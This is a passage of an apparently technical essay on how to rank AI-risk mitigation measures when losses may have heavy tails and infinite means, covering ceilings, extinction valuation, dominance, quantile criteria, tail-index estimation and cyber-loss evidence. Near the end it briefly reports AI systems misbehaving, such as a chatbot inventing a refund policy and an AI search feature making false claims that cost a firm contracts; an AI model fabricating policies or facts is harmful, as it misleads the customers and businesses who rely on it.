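In the second case, B reduces the strength of the event, but an event can be more than strong enough to destroy everything. Suppose an attack could destroy ten million units of equipment, but only one million exist. At half strength, it would still destroy them all. With a tail index of 0.5, halving the strength does not reduce the loss from 71% of the attacks that would reach the ceiling without B. A prevents some attacks entirely, so it avoids their losses however strong they would have been.

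Raising the ceiling to a billion units increases all these figures but leaves the order the same in both cases. So the two sides can agree that losses are finite, and agree on the tail index α and the ceiling, yet still rank A and B differently. When the ceiling is high and applies after halving, B leaves 0.5^α of the original expected loss, so A ranks first if α is below about 0.74. The crossover is the same when A and B are ranked by the chance of exceeding a large threshold.

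B as originally defined belongs in the first case, because it halves the actual loss from every event. But many real severity measures are closer to the second. For example, a limit on an AI agent's computing power would reduce what the agent could do, but might not reduce the harm proportionally. An agency can find out which case applies only by studying how the measure works, because records of smaller losses look the same in both.

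### When nobody knows the ceiling

A defender of expected loss can give the ceiling a probability distribution and average over it. Suppose the ceiling for C and D is either $1 trillion or $100 trillion, and the tail index is 0.8. C saves about $8 million per event with either ceiling. D saves $5.9 million per event with the lower ceiling and $17.9 million with the higher one. D therefore ranks first if the higher ceiling has a probability above about 17%.

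An agency can use this method without agreeing on a single ceiling, but high ceilings will influence the result more than their probability alone would imply. Weitzman similarly argues that a policymaker who thinks a heavy-tailed model and a thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right should stay closer to the best policy under the heavy-tailed model, because ignoring a real danger is a worse mistake than preparing for one that doesn't exist.

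The average over possible ceilings is not guaranteed to be finite. If the ceiling is independent of the size of the event, the loss exceeds x only when both the event and the ceiling are large enough, so

P(loss exceeds x) = P(event exceeds x) × P(ceiling exceeds x).

If the uncapped loss and the ceiling both follow power laws, their tail indices add. An event with an index of 0.8 therefore needs a ceiling with an index above 0.2 for the expected loss to be finite. This means that each time the proposed ceiling rises tenfold, the probability that the true one is higher must fall by more than 37%. Financial losses easily meet this condition, since nobody seriously believes that the economy contains a million times as much wealth as estimated. The condition is less obviously met when the loss includes the value of a future that might contain almost any number of people.

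### Extinction

World wealth limits how much property people can lose, but it leaves out deaths unless the agency gives them a monetary value. At the commonly used figure of $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion, about 160 times the world's wealth. This figure measures how bad the outcome would be, so it can exceed what anyone could pay.

The choice of ceiling can decide the ranking. With a tail index of 0.9, C saves $5.5 million per event. D saves $4.3 million if the ceiling is $100 trillion, so C ranks first. If the ceiling is $80,000 trillion, D saves $10.3 million and ranks first. The two sides may agree on all the facts and still choose different ceilings, because one counts only damage to the economy and the other also counts deaths.

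To show how hard it is to set an upper bound on losses, Weitzman attempts a rough valuation of human extinction. He uses a value of $10 million per life, which was about 200 years of average US income when he wrote. If greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, his heavy-tailed curve would give about a 5% chance of at least 10°C of warming. Treating that warming as the death of humanity, he multiplies 200 by 5% and finds that each person should pay about ten years' income to avoid that risk. He notes that the figure should be lower because the harm would occur centuries from now, but higher because the death of humanity may be worse than the same number of separate deaths.

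Nordhaus would still insist on a finite value for preventing a catastrophe, like the one health economists give to preventing a death, because societies tolerate small risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. That reasoning is little help in deciding whether the value should be $80,000 trillion or a thousand times more, and including future generations could easily account for the difference.

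Some measures of loss have no upper bound. *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, measures a catastrophe by the ratio of the population before it to the population after it. This ratio grows without limit as the number of survivors approaches zero, whereas the share of people killed cannot exceed 100%. The essay fits a power law to forecasts of how likely various catastrophes are by 2100. The tail index is about 0.15 for experienced forecasters' forecasts and 0.08 for subject experts', so the ratio has an infinite mean unless there is a minimum number of survivors.

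The essay assumes that the long-term benefit of saving a life is proportional to this ratio. It concludes that lives saved in normal times matter more, because the probability of a given ratio falls faster than the benefit rises. But this compares single values of the ratio, and there are ten times as many whole numbers between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100. With a tail index of 0.15, each tenfold range contributes about seven times as much expected benefit as the one before, so on the essay's own assumptions the most severe catastrophes account for most of the expected benefit.

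One commenter's more basic objection is that a power law gives zero probability to extinction, which corresponds to an infinite ratio, so the model almost rules out the event it should help evaluate. The commenter adds that a new technology could cause extinction through a mechanism absent from smaller catastrophes. If so, neither a power law fitted to smaller losses nor a ceiling placed on it would give the right probability of extinction.

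An agency could instead give extinction its own probability and a finite value, as Jones does, and use a loss distribution only for catastrophes that leave survivors. The expected loss would then be finite. But if two measures differ mainly in how much they reduce extinction risk, the agency cannot rank them against cheaper protection from ordinary losses until it chooses that value, and knowing the world's total wealth will not help it choose.

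## The view that other criteria can rank measures without a finite mean

An agency that cannot agree on a ceiling for losses can still compare how likely a large loss is under each measure, because exceedance probabilities and quantiles exist for every loss distribution. Most criteria built on them favour measure A, which prevents 40% of events, when the tail index is 0.5, and measure B, which halves every loss, when it is 0.8. Comparing the two measures event by event favours B in both cases. An agency has to choose between comparing loss distributions and comparing event by event only when the mean is infinite, because with a finite mean both always give the same ranking by average loss.

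### Dominance, quantiles and legal thresholds

First-order stochastic dominance is the least controversial criterion, because anyone who cares only about the size and probability of losses has no reason to pick a dominated measure.

However, dominance often cannot rank two measures. A dominates B at a tail index of about 0.74 or less, but neither dominates at any higher index, including every index that gives a finite mean. Dominance also cannot rank B against a cap at a million units, because B leaves smaller losses in most events while the cap prevents the worst losses.

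A quantile nearly always produces a ranking. When α is 0.8, one event in a hundred leaves a loss of more than 167 units under A and 158 under B, so B ranks first. But a quantile ignores how bad the losses beyond it are, so capping losses at a million units doesn't change the one-in-a-hundred loss. Adding quantiles across hazards can also understate the combined risk. With α = 0.5, two independent hazards can each have a one-in-a-hundred loss of 10,000 units, while the one-in-a-hundred loss from both together is about 40,000. An agency that added up its departments' figures would get about half the true number.

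Banks and insurers often use expected shortfall, the average of all the quantiles beyond a chosen one, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Chen and Wang point out that this is not very useful for infinite-mean losses, because it can be infinite. If losses cannot be negative, it is always infinite, because the mean is infinite and the other 99% of cases contribute only a finite amount to it. Expected shortfall is therefore infinite under both A and B. An alternative is to average only the quantiles between two levels, such as the one-in-a-hundred and one-in-10,000 losses. The result is finite and ranks A and B in the same order as a single large quantile does, but it ignores the worst 0.01% of cases, which may matter most.

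Laws tend to use a fixed threshold. As signed in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk as the chance that a frontier model materially contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

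We can rank A and B by the chance that an event costs more than $1 billion. If the minimum loss is $1 million and α is 0.5, that chance is 3.2% with no measure, 1.9% under A and 2.2% under B. If α is 0.8, it is 0.40% with no measure, 0.239% under A and 0.229% under B.

A fixed threshold is useful in a law because companies need to know when a duty applies. It is less useful for ranking investments, because every loss above it counts the same. Measure C removes half of the part of each loss below $1 billion, and measure D removes a tenth of the part above. At a threshold of $1 billion, C ranks first because, with α = 0.8, it brings 28% of the losses above the threshold below it, while D brings none. At a threshold of $10 billion, D ranks first. The order changes at $5.5 billion, and an agency can't determine from the definition of a catastrophe whether its threshold should be above or below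 that figure.

### Matching losses by rank

Another approach measures how much better one measure is without calculating the expected loss under either. Suppose each of two measures has a hundred equally likely outcomes. List each measure's losses from smallest to largest, subtract one list from the other place by place, and average the differences. Chen and Wang adapt this idea from an older "overtaking criterion" in economics. They prefer loss X to loss Y if

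∫ from 0 to 1 of [v(Q_X(p)) − v(Q_Y(p))] dp < 0,

where Q_X(p) is the loss that X exceeds with probability 1 − p, and v measures how bad a loss is.

Philosophers arrived at nearly the same formula while studying gambles with no expected value. Mark Colyvan's 2008 relative expectation theory compares two gambles by averaging the differences between their outcomes in the same state of the world. Colyvan, Alan Hájek and Christopher Meacham later suggested a stronger version, which compares outcomes at the same quantile instead of in the same state, and Wilkinson (2026) uses it in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. If v(x) = x, this version is the overtaking criterion.

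When the mean is finite, the integral is the difference between the two expected losses, so the criterion gives the usual ranking. When α is 0.5, B's loss is larger than A's at every place in the list and the differences add up to infinity, so A ranks first. When α is 0.8, A's advantage in the 40% of cases where it leaves no loss is only about 0.27 units per event, while B's advantage in the other 60% is infinite, so B ranks first. At the crossover of about 0.74, the large quantiles are equal and A leads by a finite 0.28 units.

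The criterion also gives the same value as expected loss when a measure's expected saving is finite. With α = 0.8, for example, removing the first 10 units of each loss is worth 3.9 units per event. But a cap on losses still has an infinite advantage over doing nothing, so an agency that follows the criterion should buy one at any price.

### When the same events point the other way

At α = 0.5, dominance and the overtaking criterion both favour A. Comparing the measures event by event, with the original losses cut off at any common level, instead favours B by 0.1 times the mean of the cut-off loss. B's lead grows as the cut-off rises. With a cut-off of a million units, the mean is 1,999 units and B leads by about 200. With a cut-off of a trillion, B leads by about 200,000.

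The exceedance curves show where B's lead comes from. With the cut-off at a million units, A is less likely than B to leave a loss above any threshold below 500,000, which adds 152 units more to B's expected loss than to A's. B leaves no losses between 500,000 and a million, because it halves losses that cannot exceed a million, and this band adds 351 units to A's expected loss and none to B's. As the cut-off rises, the band where B does better moves up and contributes more. Without a cut-off, there is no such band, and A is better at every threshold.

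With finite means, the two methods cannot conflict. The expected difference between two losses is then the difference between their expected values, however we pair the outcomes. With infinite means, the pairing matters. Côté and Wang give an example with three numbers X, Y and Z, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and consider

1/X + 1/Y − 2/Z.

Each reciprocal is a Pareto variable with α = 1. If X, Y and Z are always equal, the expression is always zero. If they are independent, its expected value is undefined. If Y = 1 − X, and Z is arranged so that 2/Z is largest when 1/X + 1/Y is largest, the expected value is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. X, Y and Z have the same individual distributions in all three cases.

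This leads to a more basic problem, which Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane trace to unbounded utilities in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They extend the theory of coherence, which roughly requires that a person's valuations never commit them to trades that add up to a guaranteed loss. They prove that when gambles resemble the St. Petersburg lottery and have infinite value, a coherent person cannot always be indifferent between two that have the same probabilities of the same outcomes.

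An example shows how a certain loss can arise. Suppose L₁, L₂ and L₃ are losses that each follow the odds of the St. Petersburg lottery: 2 units half the time, 4 units a quarter of the time, and so on. A coin toss decides which of L₁ and L₂ costs 2 units. The other costs 4 with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, and so on, and L₃ is always exactly half of it. Then

L₁ + L₂ = 2L₃ + 2

in every case. An agency that faces L₃ twice over, and regards losses with the same distribution as interchangeable, should be willing to swap one L₃ for L₁ and the other for L₂. After both swaps, it is certain to be 2 units worse off.

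An agency cannot assume, for every infinite-mean loss, both that losses with the same distribution are equally bad and that the value of a change is the sum of what it does in each event. The case for dominance relies on the first assumption, and the argument for B at α = 0.5 relies on the second. The first seems easier for a public agency to defend, because people suffer the losses that occur, not the gap between those losses and the ones that a rejected measure would have left. However, this supports A only if the model's tail is correct, since a ceiling on the original losses puts B first again.

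### Long runs and limits on harm

In 2008, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed a different substitute for the mean, the weak expectation. This is the value that the average result of many independent repetitions is almost certain to be close to. Easwaran developed it for the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The probability-weighted outcomes are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum depends on the order of addition, so the game has no expected value, but its weak expectation is ln 2, or about 0.69.

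*Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander 2011) uses a modified version of the game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Neither A nor B has a weak expectation, because the average loss per event never settles. At α = 0.5, a typical average grows in proportion to the number of events. At 0.8 it grows more slowly, rising about tenfold when the number of events rises 10,000-fold.

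Bounded utility makes the average finite by limiting how much any loss can count. If α is 0.5, every bounded scale on which larger losses are worse ranks A first, because A dominates B. If α is 0.8, the ranking depends on the bound. Suppose an agency counts each residual loss at face value up to some bound and treats anything larger as equal to the bound. B then ranks first only if the bound is more than about 295 times the minimum loss, or $295 million if the minimum is $1 million. If the bound is smaller, A ranks first because its 40% chance of leaving no loss outweighs B's advantage in the tail.

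The scale of harm doesn't have to be bounded. If a loss of x counts as a harm of x^k, the expected harm is finite when k is below α. Measure A leaves 60% of that expected harm, and measure B leaves a fraction 0.5^k of it. With α = 0.8, A ranks first if k is 0.5 and B ranks first if k is 0.78. Two agencies that agree on everything about the losses could therefore rank the measures differently because they use different values of k.

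Since k has to be less than 1, such scales count a loss of $2 billion as less than twice as bad as a loss of $1 billion. This is the opposite of ordinary risk aversion, and any scale that makes expected harm finite for these losses must eventually behave this way. If the losses are deaths, an agency using such a scale would care less about each additional million. Some people may accept this for losses too large to picture easily, but it is an odd principle for an agency whose purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

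### If no option has an expected value

Wilkinson argues that the problem extends far beyond particular hazards. If we value lives equally regardless of when people live, judge outcomes by their total value, and rank options by expected value, then every option available to anyone may lack an expected value, because every option leads to a future whose value has no mean.

One argument for this is that somebody might someday play the Pasadena game for moral stakes. If this has any positive probability, the future as a whole has no expected value. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument, because we might reasonably claim to know that nobody will ever play the game for such stakes.

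The main argument uses a model of the distant future. If humanity survives long enough, it may spread into many clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually carries them so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. In any given period, each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another. The value of this future is the total number of years the clusters last, multiplied by the average value of a year in a cluster, which could be positive or negative. The probability of very large totals falls so slowly as the totals grow that the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, which leaves the expected value undefined. Wilkinson represents this future with the Aquila game, a simpler distribution with the same key properties.

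Any positive probability that the model is correct is enough to create the problem. But the total itself has a heavy tail, with an index of 0.5, only if clusters die out at exactly the rate they establish new ones. If they die out even slightly faster, the expected total is finite. If they establish new ones faster, life may go on forever, a kind of infinite value that Wilkinson sets aside, and the total is well behaved whenever life does end.

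The argument seems to hold if the rates are uncertain. If the death rate exceeds the founding rate by δ per year, one cluster and its descendants last for an expected total of 1/δ years. If δ is uniformly distributed between zero and some positive number, the mean of 1/δ is infinite.

If Wilkinson is right, expected value cannot rank saving a child's life above doing nothing when the distant future looks the same either way. Wilkinson considers this absurd and tests alternatives on five kinds of choice. Relative expectation gives sensible answers when the options are identical, when one adds a guaranteed benefit today, and when one makes a good future more likely if humanity survives. It gives no answer in the other two, when an option changes the probability of extinction or combines several of these effects, because the differences between the options' quantiles then add up to plus infinity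 in one tail and minus infinity in the other. Weak expectation cannot handle any of the five, while risk-sensitive utility handles all of them if extreme outcomes count for much less than their face value.

Wilkinson's own repair, invariant value theory, keeps outcomes at face value:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best.
2. Ignore the worst fraction ε and the best fraction ε, and add up the rest, weighted by probability.
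3. Let ε shrink towards zero, and take the figure that the result approaches as the option's value.

An Aquila game that is symmetric around zero gets a value of zero, because the two sides cancel at every step of the trimming. Wilkinson compares two options by applying the same trimming to the differences between their quantiles, which gives a ranking in all five cases.

The repair depends on trimming both ends equally. If we ignored twice as much at the top as at the bottom, the same symmetric game would have a value of minus infinity. Wilkinson replies that only equal trimming values every symmetric gamble at its centre. This is a good reason to trim equally for anyone who already thinks symmetric gambles should have that value. The theory also violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is better.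 An agency's ranking of two policies could therefore depend on the chance that an unrelated event makes both irrelevant.

There is also a practical problem. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability that humanity survives, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value can avoid this. It is the same problem as the cap worth buying at any price, on a much larger scale. A and B involve only losses, so trimming leaves them ranked as they are under the overtaking criterion.

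### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that dominance can rank far more options than it appears to, once we account for everything a decision does not affect. Suppose a rescue has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Neither the rescue nor doing nothing dominates, because the rescue could turn out better or worse than doing nothing. But the total number of lives saved also depends on events elsewhere, whose outcomes nobody knows.

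For any target, the rescue can raise the total to the target if the background total, which is set by events elsewhere, is up to two lives short. It can lower the total below the target if the background total is less than one life above. The first range is twice as wide. So unless the probability density of the background total changes by more than a factor of two within a span of three lives, the rescue makes the total more likely to reach any given target, and therefore dominates.

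Tarsney proves a general version, which depends on several assumptions:

- The value of the outcome is the sum of a background part and a part that comes from the option.
- The background part is independent of the choice and of how the chosen option turns out.
- Extreme values of the background become rare no faster than in an exponential distribution.
- The background is widely spread compared with what is at stake in the decision.

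Under these conditions, an option with a higher expected value dominates if the stakes are finite and the background is uncertain enough. The probability of success needed for dominance can be close to the probability at which expected value favours the option. If the rescue saves two lives with probability p and loses one with probability 50%, expected value favours it when p is above 25%. If the background total has a 95% chance of being within 500 lives of its centre, the rescue dominates when p is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives instead, expected value favours the rescue when p is above 0.025%, but the rescue dominates only when p is above about 0.30%. Dominance therefore gives much more freedom to decline a small chance of an enormous benefit.

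The same reasoning can rank A and B, though this calculation is original. Suppose α is 0.8 and the losses from everything else follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. B then dominates A if the middle half of that distribution spans more than about 630 times the minimum loss. With a minimum loss of $1 million, that is about $630 million, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a large country's yearly losses. If α is 0.74 or less, A dominates B even without background losses, and adding independent background losses never reverses dominance. With enough background uncertainty, dominance therefore ranks A and B the same way as the overtaking criterion.

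Dominance also limits what an agency must pay for a cap, whereas expected loss would set no limit. With α = 0.8, a cap at a billion units reduces the chance of exceeding any threshold by at most 1 in 16 million. The price of the cap is a certain loss, which makes the total more likely to exceed thresholds near the middle of the background distribution. If the middle half of that distribution spans $1.4 trillion, dominance never requires an agency to pay more than about $130,000 per event for the cap.

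Dominance can also rank measures when the background loss has an infinite mean. If an agency's accounts include even one hazard with an infinite mean, the expected total loss is infinite whatever the agency does, even if all the measures it is considering concern hazards with finite means.

Independence is the hardest assumption to accept for AI, because systems with a shared flaw may cause losses together. Background losses would then be largest when the measure matters most, so the calculation for A and B would need a model of how those losses depend on one another.

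Tarsney presents dominance as a general theory of rational choice, in which any option is permissible unless another dominates it. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this absurd and would use dominance only when expected values fail. This limited use is enough for ranking safety measures. An agency could rank by expected loss wherever it has good reason to believe the mean is finite, and by dominance elsewhere.

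### Where the criteria agree

The table assumes Pareto losses with a minimum of $1 million and, except where it mentions a cut-off, no ceiling.

| Criterion | A or B, α = 0.5 | A or B, α = 0.8 | C or D, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | A | no ranking | no ranking |
| Dominance with enough background uncertainty | A | B | D |
| One-in-a-hundred loss | A | B | C |
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | A | B | C |
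| Expected shortfall | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
| Overtaking criterion | A | B | D |
| Weak expectation | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
| Harm counted at face value up to a bound | A | B if the bound is above $295 million | D if the bound is above about $9 trillion |
| Same events, original losses cut off at $100 trillion | B | B | D |

Two measures are easiest to compare when both work by reducing how often events occur. If one prevents 50% of events and the other 40%, and neither is more likely to stop large events than small ones, the first leaves a lower probability of losses above every threshold, whatever the tail index.

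C and D are both severity measures, and under each, a larger event always leaves a larger loss. The worst outcomes under C and D therefore come from the same event, so matching losses by rank gives the same result as matching them by event. The criteria differ only in how much weight they give the far tail. A quantile or a legal threshold favours C because it ignores nearly all of D's effect, whereas the overtaking criterion favours D because it counts losses of any size. For D to dominate, the middle half of the distribution of background losses would have to span about $19 trillion, so even dominance ranks D first only for an agency that is very uncertain about losses in the world as a whole.

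The conflict over pairing arises when an agency compares A with B, because A may stop a huge event and miss a small one. The largest loss under A and the largest under B may then come from different events. Comparing probabilities alone can therefore favour either measure, depending on α, but comparing what the measures do in each event, up to a common cut-off, favours B for every α.

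## Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed enough to have an infinite mean

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the tail index for AI losses. Many estimates for other hazards, including cyber losses, nuclear accidents and operational losses at banks, are below 1, which implies an infinite mean. It is uncertain whether AI losses have a similar tail, because too few large ones have been recorded to fit a tail and the known mechanisms could make it either heavy or light.

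### How to estimate a tail index

The Hill estimator is a standard method for estimating α using only the k largest losses in a record. The analyst divides each of these losses by the smallest of them, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio and averages the results. The estimate of α is 1 divided by that average. For a Pareto loss, the logarithm of the ratio of the loss to its minimum has a mean of exactly 1/α, so the method works even when the loss itself has an infinite mean.

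Suppose the five largest losses on record are $100 million, $40 million, $20 million, $12 million and $10 million. Dividing each by the smallest and taking natural logarithms gives 2.30, 1.39, 0.69, 0.18 and 0. These average 0.91, so the estimated tail index is 1/0.91, or about 1.10. Chen and Wang note that some versions of the estimator divide the sum by k − 1 instead of k, which here gives 0.88. The mean is finite only if the index is above 1, so with this few losses, the choice of divisor can determine whether the estimate implies a finite mean.

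The standard error of the estimated tail index α is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of largest losses used, and the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. An estimate of 0.9 from the 50 largest losses has an approximate 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.15, so the mean could be finite or infinite. For the whole interval to fall below 1, the estimate must use about 21 losses if it is 0.7, 62 if it is 0.8 and 312 if it is 0.9. Analysts often fit only the top 1% to 5% of a record, so 312 tail losses would require a record of roughly 6,000 to 31,000 losses.

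These calculations assume that the analyst knows where the power law begins. In practice, analysts plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it barely changes. Chen and Wang show that the estimate for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada, settles at about 0.85 near the top 5% of the record, but the plot for AT&T's stock has no stable range. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) proposes a method that detects the threshold automatically.

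A more serious problem is that the Hill estimator returns a tail index even for losses that don't follow a power law. A lognormal loss, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, always has a finite mean. But if that logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, the estimator gives about 0.80 for the top 5% of losses, 0.98 for the top 1% and 1.20 for the top 0.1%. An analyst with a few thousand losses might have too few extreme ones to see the estimate rise above 1.

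Another method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. For a very wide class of distributions, the excesses come to follow this form as the threshold rises. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. Unlike the Hill estimator, this method can also find a thin tail (ξ = 0) or a loss ceiling (negative ξ). The price is precision. An estimate of 0.9 from the same 50 losses would have an interval of roughly 0.43 to 1.37.

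Analysts often check the fit with a mean-excess plot, which shows how far losses above each threshold exceed it on average. For a Pareto loss with a finite mean, this average is v/(α − 1) at threshold v, so the plot should be a straight line. With α = 1.5, losses above $10 million exceed that threshold by $20 million on average.

If the mean is infinite, so is the true mean excess at every threshold, but the estimate from any sample is finite. Ghosh and Resnick (2009) proved in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* that, as the sample grows, the plot then approaches a random curve instead of a fixed line. For α below 1, the curve is proportional to v^α, and its height varies from sample to sample because a few enormous losses determine it. When α is 0.9, the curve is nearly straight, so a line can appear to fit the plot well. But an analyst who estimates α from a line with upward slope s gets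 1 + 1/s, which is always above 1 and implies a finite mean, so the plot cannot reveal an infinite one. Chen and Wang point to a 2023 diagnostic by Klar that doesn't need a finite mean.

### Tail indices of other hazards

Chen and Wang collect estimates from many fields. For cyber losses, they cite Eling and Schnell (2020) and Eling and Wirfs (2019). In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, Eling and Wirfs took the cyber losses from a database of operational losses and modelled the extreme ones separately from everyday ones. Chen and Wang's figures for nuclear power accidents come from Hofert and Wüthrich (2012), for information technology projects from Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022), and for earthquakes from Ibragimov and colleagues (2009). The largest dataset, which Moscadelli analysed in *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004), covers losses that banks reported to the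 Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors.

| Hazard | Tail index | Study | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Eling and Wirfs; Eling and Schnell | Cyber losses from an operational-loss database (Eling and Wirfs) |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | Hofert and Wüthrich | Losses from past accidents |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7 to 1.2 | Moscadelli | Over 47,000 losses from 89 banks, in eight business lines |
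| IT cost overruns | can be 1 or less | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | The largest overruns on IT projects |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Ibragimov and colleagues | Derived from seismic theory |

Six of the eight business lines in the banking study had an estimate below 1, but only two were significantly below it at the 95% level. Even tens of thousands of losses were too few to determine, for most lines, whether the mean was infinite.

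The table doesn't show how common infinite means are, because Chen and Wang were looking for examples of them. They also mention a Swiss regulatory document whose default tail indices for major damage insurance range from 1 to 2. The default is exactly 1 only for some aircraft insurance, so most of those lines have a finite mean.

The cyber figures also depend on which losses reach a database. According to *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German…*, nobody can ensure that the public databases behind many of these studies are representative, and they are especially incomplete for smaller firms and smaller events. These gaps could make the tail look heavier than it is. If the chance of a loss being recorded is proportional to its size to the power 0.4, so that a loss ten times as large is 2.5 times as likely to appear, a true tail index of 1.1 will look like 0.7. The distortion ends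 at the size above which every loss is recorded, but a fit to smaller losses would not reveal where it ends.

### What newer cyber evidence adds

Henderson and colleagues used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 instead of public databases. They had a language model sort the claims into isolated losses and those with a shared cause, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. Four were known catastrophes that each cost roughly $1 billion or more. They calculated the tail index of 0.74 from victim counts, using weights to adjust for how many claims they had from each year.

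Henderson and colleagues found that a power law passed their test of fit. A lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted slightly better, though not significantly, and either would make the mean finite. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

They estimate that an event the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, happens about every 4 years and one a hundred times as large about every 206 years. They put the loss from the larger event at up to $200 billion, which they consider manageable for insurers. But that conclusion leaves out even larger events, which add more to the expected loss, as they should when the index is below 1. Multiplying each loss by its yearly frequency gives about $0.5 billion a year for the MOVEit-sized event, $1 billion for one a hundred times as large, and $2.2 billion for one a thousand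 times as large. The estimates are also very unstable. When they refitted the model to resampled data, the 206-year figure had a standard deviation of 621 years.

The number of victims may also be a poor measure of money lost. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. If the total loss grows as the number of victims to the power c, the tail index of the loss is 0.74/c. With c = 1 the mean is infinite, but a fairly modest drop to c = 0.7 raises the index to about 1.06, which makes the mean finite.

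### Which hazards resemble AI

Cyber losses are the closest match for losses from AI agents that attackers hijack or that damage the systems they run on. Both involve widely shared software, intelligent adversaries and harm that can copy itself. Bank losses are a better guide to losses from ordinary mistakes, such as an agent making bad payments, because most of these mistakes harm one firm and its customers.

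Nuclear accidents resemble failures at an AI developer in that a complex, closely supervised technology occasionally fails very badly. But unlike a reactor, an AI model can run in thousands of places at once. Earthquakes have even less in common with AI, because their heavy tail doesn't come from an adversary or from copying. Cost overruns fall mainly on whoever pays for the project, so they are a better guide to losses from failed AI deployments than to harm to others. For an AI-assisted biological attack, past pandemics would be a better comparison than anything in the table, and their death tolls also fit an infinite-mean model when the fit ignores the size of the population.

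AI losses may therefore be a mixture of several hazards, and the hazard with the heaviest tail produces most of the losses above some level. Suppose 99% of AI incidents have a tail index of 1.5 and 1% have an index of 0.7, with a minimum loss of $1 million for both. The mixture has an infinite mean, but incidents with the 0.7 index account for most losses only above about $312 million, a level that one incident in 2,800 exceeds. An analyst with a thousand incidents would probably estimate an index well above 1.

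### What researchers have measured for AI

The nearest thing to a tail index for AI measures how severe a language model's errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked each of 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions and scored the severity of each error on a scale up to 4, where the top scores mean confident fabrication. Wang then used a method from earthquake research to estimate a slope b for each model, where each extra point of severity makes errors 10^b times rarer. Across the models, b ranged from 0.57 to 1.31 when other language models scored the errors, and from 0.72 to 1.27 when people did.

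If each extra point on the scale meant a tenfold larger loss, the slope b would be the tail index, and it would be below 1 for some models and above 1 for others. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12, so the mean loss would be infinite for DeepSeek-V3.2 and finite for Ministral-14B. However, nobody has established how much larger a loss each point represents. Every index would be above 1 if a point meant a threefold larger loss, and below 1 if it meant a hundredfold larger loss. The scale also has a maximum, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any model.

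In the same study, Wang tried to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and never too high. The slopes were similar on both sets, but hard questions produced more errors of every severity. So even with a correct tail index for today's uses of AI, we might underestimate how often severe losses will occur once people use AI for harder work.

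Recent work on managing AI risk does not rely on an estimate of how heavy the tail of AI losses is. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to underwrite AI agents, uses public loss events only to check that its range of severities is plausible. These events range from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, takes what seems the right approach for now by allowing tail measures only where a defensible loss distribution exists and calling for stress scenarios otherwise.

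### Signs of a thickening tail

Trout and colleagues base their warning about the tail largely on individual cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, saying that false claims in an AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Anthropic's Mythos models have proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. One index of harmful incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, which suggests that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy and cover a short period.

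Record losses can grow without the tail getting heavier. If the distribution of losses stays the same, the typical largest loss grows in proportion to N^(1/α), where N is the number of incidents. When the number of incidents quadruples, as it did on that index over two years, the typical record rises 2.5-fold if α is 1.5 and 5.7-fold if α is 0.8. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than that. But moving AI into more valuable work could make every loss larger without changing α, which measures how quickly losses become rarer as their size increases.

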